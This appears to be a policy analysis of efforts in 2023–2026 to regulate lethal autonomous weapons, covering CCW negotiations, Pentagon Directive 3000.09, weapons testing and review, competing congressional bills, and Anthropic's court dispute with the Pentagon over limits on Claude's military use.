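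Supporters began to press for a treaty outside the CCW. In February 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states meeting in Costa Rica called for urgent negotiations, the ICRC noted. In October, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric asked states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. Delegates were still citing that deadline two years later, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. Within weeks of the appeal, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted its first resolution on the subject, Atlas of Wars reported. The CCW responded by giving its expert group a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

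Support for moving on to negotiations grew while the group worked. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 states, called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that had taken this position, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. There was less urgency at the convention's annual meeting in November 2025, which was cut from three days to one and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

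In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a binding protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with a draft protocol due in 2028. On 29 October the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold's reports appear in the newsletter of Lex International, a Geneva group that favours a treaty, so these detailed accounts come from one side of the argument.

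That vote overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. The better measure is Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count made halfway through the Review Conference in November. Its title still slightly overstates support, since JURIST describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. They are nonetheless a clear majority of the states with a stated interest in the matter.

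*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the conference's first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Diplomats got round this by continuing informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding provisions. Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

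*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft mandate was weakened over the last night of talks. A protocol became an instrument with a "presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed. A Brazilian diplomat said that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland, all sponsors of the October proposal, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

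While Russia was openly blocking the two o'clock draft, any other government that disliked it had no need to say so. This makes it hard to know what the others would have accepted.

The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop the instrument and is then to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted that states had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots had urged states beforehand to reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol.

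The Swiss have a point, because the group is now to draft an instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate covered only the elements of one. But states have still not settled whether the instrument will be legally binding, a question they set aside in 2023, and any party can veto a decision on it. The ICRC's verdict is closer to the practical result, because the states that prevented a binding mandate in 2026 can also prevent a binding text in 2028.

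### The consensus rule and the ways round it

Consensus in the CCW means that a decision passes only if no party objects. The argument for this rule is that rules the main military powers have agreed to are more likely to change how those powers fight. But the convention has produced no new protocol since 2003. A protocol binds only the states that choose to join it, so the veto lets a state block rules that would not have bound it anyway. Russia could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. Instead it contested the word "negotiate", which suggests that it expected a treaty among other states to put it at a disadvantage.

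One option is the General Assembly, which decides by vote and could convene a treaty conference over the objections of a few states. It has already held its own consultations under a 2024 resolution, where the chair of the CCW group, Robert in den Bosch, briefed states that had not followed the Geneva talks (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). So far, though, the Assembly has supported the CCW rather than competed with it. Its 2025 resolution, which 156 states backed in committee, only encouraged "further exchanges", which disappointed Stop Killer Robots. The 163 votes in October 2026 were for negotiations within the CCW. It is unknown how many of those governments would vote to move the talks to New York, and some surely preferred a forum where Russia and the United States could block an agreement.

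Alternatively, willing states could negotiate their own treaty, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would not need to weaken the text to satisfy opponents, so they could restore the ban on targeting people and the cap on strikes. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will now have to look outside the CCW.

The obvious objection is that the countries with the most advanced weapons would stay out. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against even the October resolution, and Lex International described India as another key opponent of negotiations, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they start, which few armies would want.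 A treaty without these states might mainly restrain armies that had no such weapons, and it could put members at a disadvantage against a neighbour that had them.

Supporters reply that a treaty can influence states that never sign it. Its members could refuse to host banned weapons or to take part in joint operations that use them, which would matter to the United States if close allies joined. Banks and component makers in member states might stop financing the weapons or supplying parts for them. Over time, a rule that enough states follow as a legal duty can also become customary law, which binds even states outside the treaty.

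Customary law is the least promising of these routes for the hardest cases. A state that objects openly and consistently while a customary rule is forming is generally not bound by it, and opponents are already putting objections on record. Türkiye told the expert group in September that accepting the draft did not mean it recognised the contents as customary law. Pressure through allies and suppliers does not need an opponent's consent, but it works best on countries that depend on treaty members for bases, parts or money. The United States and Israel are more exposed to it than Russia, which has fought since 2022 under heavy Western sanctions.

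## The case for existing law and national military rules

A campaigner quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) says that only about a dozen states oppose a binding treaty. They include the United States, Russia and Israel. The American and Russian governments both say that people must be accountable for the use of force, that the law of war already covers every weapon, and that each state should decide how to apply that law to autonomous weapons. Their arguments differ, and only the American one comes with a detailed public rulebook, Directive 3000.09.

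### How the American and Russian arguments differ

American delegates argue that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precautions, so a treaty need not define human control separately, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). They defend the directive's flexible wording by arguing, for example, that a system defending a base against a drone attack may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition over a city. At the CCW expert group in March 2026, they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". This wording focuses on the commander's conduct, but it could also excuse an officer who honestly trusted a bad recommendation.

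Russia accepts the word "control" but denies that other states may define it. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it called human control an important constraint and listed ways to exercise it, including limits on target types, area, duration and scale. The ICRC wants much the same limits in a treaty, so Russia's main objection is to being bound by them. Russia says "meaningful human control" has no general relation to law and only politicises the talks. It also defines autonomous weapons as unmanned systems "other than ordnance", which on a natural reading excludes loitering munitions, since they are ordnance.

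The strongest argument in the shared position is that general rules do not go out of date. The duty of distinction binds a pilot, a missile crew and the commander of a drone swarm, and no engineer can design a weapon that escapes it. A treaty that defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, however, gives manufacturers a reason to build weapons that fall just outside the definition.

But states have often added specific rules to the general ones. In 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, although the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The United States and Russia later joined the protocol.

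### Whether autonomy would spare civilians

Both governments also argue that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths. A machine does not get tired or frightened, and it can wait before firing because no soldier dies if the enemy destroys it. Russia's submission adds that machines avoid errors caused by an operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes", but those attitudes also lead some soldiers to refuse unlawful orders.

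The evidence for this benefit is thin. Better aim helps only if the target is right. Early in the Iran war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in Ukraine in 2025, a total 120% higher than in 2024, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). Russian operators have deliberately hunted civilians with drones steered through fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed. The essay concludes that Russia's AI-assisted weapons have so far reduced compliance with the law. But these operators had live video and could have broken off an attack at any moment, so the deaths are weak evidence of what an autonomous weapon would do. They do weaken Russia's request that others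 trust each state to choose its own form of control. They are also a problem for treaty supporters, because a government that ignores the long-standing ban on attacking civilians may ignore a new rule too.

A more practical argument is that armies want reliable weapons for their own sake, since a drone that attacks its own side is useless to a commander. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that this makes him less worried about a rewrite of the directive. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, gave another military reason for caution in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. A host country might close its bases or airspace to US forces if an American weapon killed civilians there, and an adversary might manipulate the weapon to bring this about.

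Armies want reliable weapons, but this only partly protects civilians. Under Directive 3000.09, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The military decides what is acceptable, and it may accept more risk when it is losing.

### Directive 3000.09 from proposal to battlefield

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), said the core was unchanged. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) also found more clarity than substantial change. *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) said the revision seemed designed to make such weapons easier to field. Both readings can be right, since developers who know exactly how to get approval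 are more likely to seek it.

Officials must first determine whether the directive covers the system. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, and anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion covers targeting software such as Maven. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

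Every covered weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". It must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator. Only some covered weapons need approval from senior officials.

| System | Covered? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft | Yes | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
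| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while the crew can stop it | Yes | No, because it defends a crewed ship against objects |
| Sentry gun that selects and shoots people | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that searches an area for any radar | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic jammer that disables drones without physical force | Yes | No |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer | No | No |

The boundary between the first and fourth rows depends on whether an operator has chosen a "specific target group". Just Security suggests that the directive's examples may rule out broad categories such as "any armoured vehicle", but the directive's glossary explicitly excludes any general class of target, and even a particular model of tank. A drone told to attack any tank of a certain model therefore counts as autonomous.

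For a weapon that needs senior review, the first approval comes before formal development. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that a test plan and a preliminary legal review exist. Formal development usually starts only after a preliminary design review, so engineers can do much of the early work before senior officials have to approve the weapon.

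The next requirement is testing, which applies to exempt weapons too. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for unplanned behaviour, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. The directive's standard is "sufficient confidence", and officials set the minimum thresholds for reliability.

Before a weapon is fielded, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief on the panel. By this stage, the developers must have demonstrated that trained operators can exercise judgement with the actual controls, and lawyers must have finished their review. A prototype sent on real operations counts as fielded, so a service cannot avoid this step by calling a weapon experimental. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon must go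 through both approvals again.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of these officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or say when a waiver expires. A waiver removes the check by officials outside the service that wants the weapon. The duties to test the weapon, obey the law of war and allow for human judgement still apply, because they appear elsewhere in the directive. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

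Outsiders cannot tell how well any of this works. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive does not require this, since it defines weapons that can attack without further human intervention and sets out how to get them approved.

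### Weapons reviews and software that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy.

Reviewers first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then consider whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether users can aim it at a military objective and limit its effects. For an autonomous weapon, this means finding out what it recognises, how often it is wrong and in what surroundings. They may approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns. Their approval covers the weapon's expected uses, and commanders must still judge whether each attack is lawful.

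More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but counts from the late 2010s found fewer than 20 that were known to review weapons regularly. The true number may be higher. Russia notes in its submission that Article 36 prescribes no method and does not oblige states to publish results. It concludes that states regulate reviews well at national level and need no common procedure. But without published results, other governments cannot check how well those reviews are regulated.

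Software makes the task harder because it can change after a weapon has been reviewed. If engineers retrain a drone to recognise tanks hidden under camouflage nets, it may also start to identify market stalls covered with tarpaulins as tanks, and nobody would learn this by reading the code.

Testing can find such errors, but it takes many trials. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that it misidentifies fewer than one object in 1,000, they need roughly 3,000 trials without an error. An update can change how the weapon behaves, so strictly speaking they should repeat the trials after each one. With weekly updates, that would mean 156,000 trials a year. Simulations can provide that many trials, but only for situations that somebody thought to simulate.

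Directive 3000.09 deals with this better than Article 36 does, because it calls for further testing after changes and for monitoring once a weapon is in use. But the Pentagon also wants weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly, partly to correct dangerous behaviour, and every correction is itself a change that needs testing. A limited number of testers do this work, and Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational-testing office in 2025.

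### Voluntary commitments between states

The United States has promoted its approach abroad through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department issued in November 2023. The non-binding declaration asks governments to conduct legal reviews, train personnel, test systems throughout their lives and have senior officials oversee high-risk uses. By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, not including Russia or China, and the Congressional Research Service still gave that figure in March 2026.

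The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits to try to include more of the major powers. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, and the United States and China did not.

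Supporters of voluntary commitments say that such commitments can attract governments that would refuse a treaty. The first summit is good evidence for this, but the third is evidence against it, because the United States declined even non-binding principles. That refusal also makes it harder to believe that the United States opposes a treaty mainly because it prefers practical cooperation.

### What changed in 2026

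The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days from 5 June to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update is to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The memorandum also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It calls for reliable and controllable AI, defining controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, but does not use the phrase "human judgment".

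Gallego sent a letter a week later, asking how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that begin with a recommendation from decision-support software, and how the Pentagon would balance speed against the risk of enemy manipulation. The senator also asked what would protect civilians in host countries, whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who was working on civilian harm. Gallego wanted answers by 26 June. None had arrived when NOTUS spoke to the senator before that deadline.

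The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. That week *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, was still urging the Pentagon to write human control into the update. As of early December, neither a revised directive nor any report that Hegseth has issued one can be found. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may not have made it public. The law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, so a few legislators may know more. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

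A change to targeting doctrine could matter more, because doctrine covers the planning software that the directive leaves out. Bloomberg reported in June, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon had revised its doctrine on choosing targets and expected AI to play a larger part in future. This account is second-hand, from *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) by Life.ru, a Russian outlet with state funding. The headline, which translates as "The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars", goes further than the article's summary of the report. If the summary is accurate, the 2018 targeting manual, which warns against relying on automation, may no longer be current.

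Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, to be led by a four-star officer. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology.

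*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that set the timetable. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the memo says that without legislation Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

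The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and in large numbers. Its planners also want "service-like authorities", which could allow it to buy weapons as well as direct their use. Directive 3000.09 mostly separates these jobs. The services develop weapons and submit them for review, and combatant commanders use them as approved. Special Operations Command already does both, and the directive gives its commander both sets of duties. The 2023 directive does not mention the new command, so the Pentagon must decide which of those duties its commander takes on.

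### Whether "appropriate" is a standard at all

Critics of the directive say that nobody has defined "appropriate" and that the executive can rewrite the rule at will. Its defenders reply that this flexibility is deliberate, and they have a point about speed. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. The CCW, meanwhile, has discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years without agreeing binding rules.

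Vague standards are also common in law. Drivers must take "reasonable care", and the phrase works because courts apply it case by case and publish their reasons. Officials could clarify "appropriate" in the same way through the senior reviews. When they approve a radar-hunting drone, they have to decide what its operator must know, how long it may fly and over what area. But they do not publish these decisions, so outsiders cannot see whether the standard is strict or has slipped since the last review. Weapons that skip the senior review do not receive even an unpublished ruling of this kind.

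The directive's core survived from 2012 to 2023 under three presidents from both parties, which suggests that a military can keep to a rule that nobody forces on it. But a single memorandum then reopened it with a 90-day deadline. The Pentagon can tighten the rule as easily as loosen it, but in 2026 the pressure was mostly towards faster deployment.

The Pentagon could define the standard without adopting one fixed rule. The directive already treats weapons differently according to their use, and the Pentagon could set minimum requirements for each category without disarming its ships. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, an Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) urges it to write down rules on certification, authority, restriction and accountability. The Lieber Institute's essay on the American position likewise proposes stricter control for high-risk functions and a minimum procedure for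 reviews. A Senate bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law for planning attacks, but NOTUS reports that it does not specify what that judgement would involve.

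## The case for limits the military cannot waive alone: statutes, courts and suppliers

The June 2026 memorandum ordering a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 needed only the president's signature. The directive itself allows the Pentagon's deputy secretary to waive the senior reviews it requires. Critics object that those who use force should not be free to set their own limits and then lift them. The objection applies even to careful officers. An army that is losing has the strongest reasons to relax a rule, and its commanders may be right about how badly they need a weapon. But they are poorly placed to decide whether that need should outweigh the risk to other people.

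The critics propose either that Congress put the limits in a statute, which no president can change by memorandum, or that the companies that supply AI refuse to let the military use it for certain purposes. Elected legislators are slow and often know little about the software. People at the companies know it well, but relying on them would give a check on the military to people nobody elected.

### The Senate committee's draft

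Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set military policy and authorise spending. Because the act nearly always passes, legislators attach measures to it that might never get a vote of their own. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the 2027 act by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

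The draft keeps the directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and tries to specify what it requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), human operators must be able to supervise each system, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control through fail-safes. The system must send them enough data to follow what it is doing, and the military must keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets.

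For a drone that hunts radars, this would mean somebody can follow its flight, call it off, and find out afterwards why it attacked a particular truck. Jamming makes the first two much harder, and they become impossible if the radio link fails. A strict reading would therefore rule out the weapons commanders most want for a jammed battlefield. On a looser reading, the operator would supervise while the link lasted and rely on the fail-safe after that.

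The records may matter more than the controls, because an inquiry into a wrongful strike could use them to trace responsibility beyond the officer who approved it to whoever chose the data or set the threshold.

The draft would also write the Pentagon's existing review process into law and add criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational-testing office would have to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might not have enough staff to do this. The draft would create a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters, and engineers can learn from them before anyone dies.

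Finally, the draft bans the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but it does not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets.

The committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, which helps explain why Republicans accepted rules that largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also appealed to both parties in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which cites Vice President JD Vance's calls to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands.

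The draft includes an amendment by Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona. It is meant to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The amendment would only partly override the president's June memorandum, although Small Wars Journal (2026) says it would effectively do so. Because a statute outranks a memorandum, the Pentagon could no longer delete the standard, but its officials would still decide what counts as "appropriate" in each case. The specific duties, such as keeping records, would be harder to interpret away.

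### Who decides, and who can make an exception

The House Armed Services Committee took a different approach in its own version of the act, and three Democratic senators introduced separate bills. Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March. In June, Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* and Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. The bills differ most on who can lift the limits.

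| Proposal | Who must decide on force | Who can make an exception |
|---|---|---|
| House committee | Left to the Pentagon, which would write rules for planning and targeting software | The Pentagon, under its own rules |
| Slotkin | People exercising "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | The defense secretary personally, for up to a year at a time |
| Schiff | A designated commander | Nobody, though the bill exempts some systems |
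| Gillibrand | An identified person or chain of command, able to stop the system | Congress, for three years at a time |

The House committee's version covers the largest gap in Directive 3000.09. It would extend the directive to AI that helps plan operations, develop targets, match weapons to them or recommend attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change", since planners had used such software extensively in the Iran war. A program that gives an officer 100 names would come under the rules. But the Pentagon would write those rules, so the military would keep control of the directive.

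Slotkin's bill would require the military to follow Directive 3000.09 as it stood on 25 January 2023, so the Pentagon could not loosen the law by rewriting the directive. But the bill's waiver is surprisingly generous. It would let the secretary suspend the human-judgement requirement itself, whereas the directive's waiver removes only the senior review. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver and notify Congress within five days of issuing it.

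The secretary would also have to certify that the system goes against the commander's intent no more often than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions. If trained crews get one target in 50 wrong, testers would need about 150 trials without an error to be 95% confident that the machine does no worse. They would first need a reliable error rate for the crews, which is hard to get because many mistakes in combat are discovered late or never. An overall error rate could also hide a pattern, such as a machine that makes fewer errors than the crews but makes most of them against buses. And because the standard is the commander's intent, a weapon that carried out a reckless commander's wishes would meet it.

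This waiver is also hard to reconcile with Senator Slotkin's own argument. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act* says that some decisions must stay human "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". If that is right, a machine's accuracy should not justify an exemption. The bill applies the principle consistently only to nuclear launch, where it allows no waiver.

Schiff's bill has no waiver. It makes a designated commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, and gives that commander "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". But it defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. In a large war, that could be a general accountable for thousands of strikes who knows almost nothing about each one.

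The bill also exempts defences against incoming munitions when there is no time to approve each shot and no foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring anyone. It exempts systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets, so the list of 100 names would probably be exempt. The secretary would have to stop using any weapon that does not comply, but the same clause requires a justification of its "continued use", a contradiction the Pentagon's lawyers would surely exploit.

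Gillibrand's bill takes the critics' principle furthest. It would ban autonomous weapons except for a few defensive and non-lethal uses. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would stay legal if its crew could intervene, but a drone that finds and attacks radars would not. To field any other autonomous weapon, the secretary would have to ask Congress for a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the approval would lapse after three years. If Congress did nothing, the weapon would stay illegal, whereas Slotkin's bill would let it go ahead.

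The obvious objection is that this process could be too slow. The bill would release the resolution from committee after 20 days and limit Senate debate to ten hours, so a determined majority could act within weeks, but an army under attack may need a decision sooner. The statement of military necessity and the legal opinion would also be in a classified annex, which would leave the public with little to debate.

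Her bill also covers targeting software. An official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to approve it, and the people accountable for its use must have training, information about the basis of its recommendations, and a practical ability to stop it. Those are most of the conditions for real judgement, but the bill does not guarantee time to think. That omission matters because, as Just Security warns, people may trust AI too much even when they are formally in control. Schiff's bill comes closer, since it says that testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time and can reject a recommendation.

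Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports congressional oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves. His concern is a good reason to put duties such as testing and record-keeping in statute and leave error thresholds to regulations. It is a weaker objection to a ban that expires, because Congress then has to revisit the question.

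### The compromise text of 8 December

The defence analyst Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after a year of public disputes. Both bills stalled in July. The House defeated the rule for debating its bill. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate on its own, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, still had to compare it with the Senate committee's text.

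The House Armed Services Committee released a compromise National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 on the evening of 8 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*), before either chamber had voted on it. The bill meets President Trump's request for defence spending but leaves out a further $350 billion that the White House wanted (Carter, 2026, *What’s in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*).

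The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include standards for autonomous defences against small drones, requirements for the autonomy of unmanned ships, and a section on the leadership of the operational-testing office. None of their section headings mentions human judgement over the use of force. The House Armed Services Committee had placed its targeting-software provision much later in the bill, as section 1513. It is unconfirmed whether that provision or the Senate committee's rules survived, so both are best treated as proposals.

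### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

While Congress was drafting limits, Anthropic was already trying to impose its own as a supplier. It had relaxed its usual terms for national-security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the appeals court's opinion to reconstruct what happened next.

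In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Amodei argued publicly the same day that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence.

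The war with Iran began two days later, and US forces used Claude through Maven during the fighting. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Anthropic learned of this by email the next day. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

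That deadline, which ran until early September, can support either side. If the Pentagon really feared that Anthropic would interfere with its systems, six months in the middle of a war was a long time to leave Claude in place. But software that staff rely on every day is hard to replace quickly, and the Pentagon could say that this dependence was what worried it.

### Two laws and two rulings

The government had made parallel designations under different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

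The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a security risk covered by the statute.

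According to the law firm, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a risk. Anthropic has said in court filings that it cannot alter Claude or switch it off once the military is running it. Even if that is true of a model already installed, the Pentagon would still depend on the company for the next version. Eastman (2026) writes in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* that the government claims a right not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

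That right is hard to dispute, but the Pentagon could have exercised it by letting the contract lapse. A risk designation goes further, because it also affects other contractors that use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the trade group CCIA complains that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure what might trigger a designation.

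Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also warns that businesses could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

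On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full D.C. Circuit would probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for the forecast, since the court rejects most requests for a full-court rehearing.

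The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The California court examined why the government had punished Anthropic, while the majority in Washington examined whether the Pentagon had enough support for its finding of risk. An official can have a plausible security concern and still act out of anger at a critic. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

### What OpenAI accepted

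OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within two days of Anthropic's refusal. The company said publicly that the military could use its models for all lawful purposes. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software, and that its security-cleared staff would stay involved.

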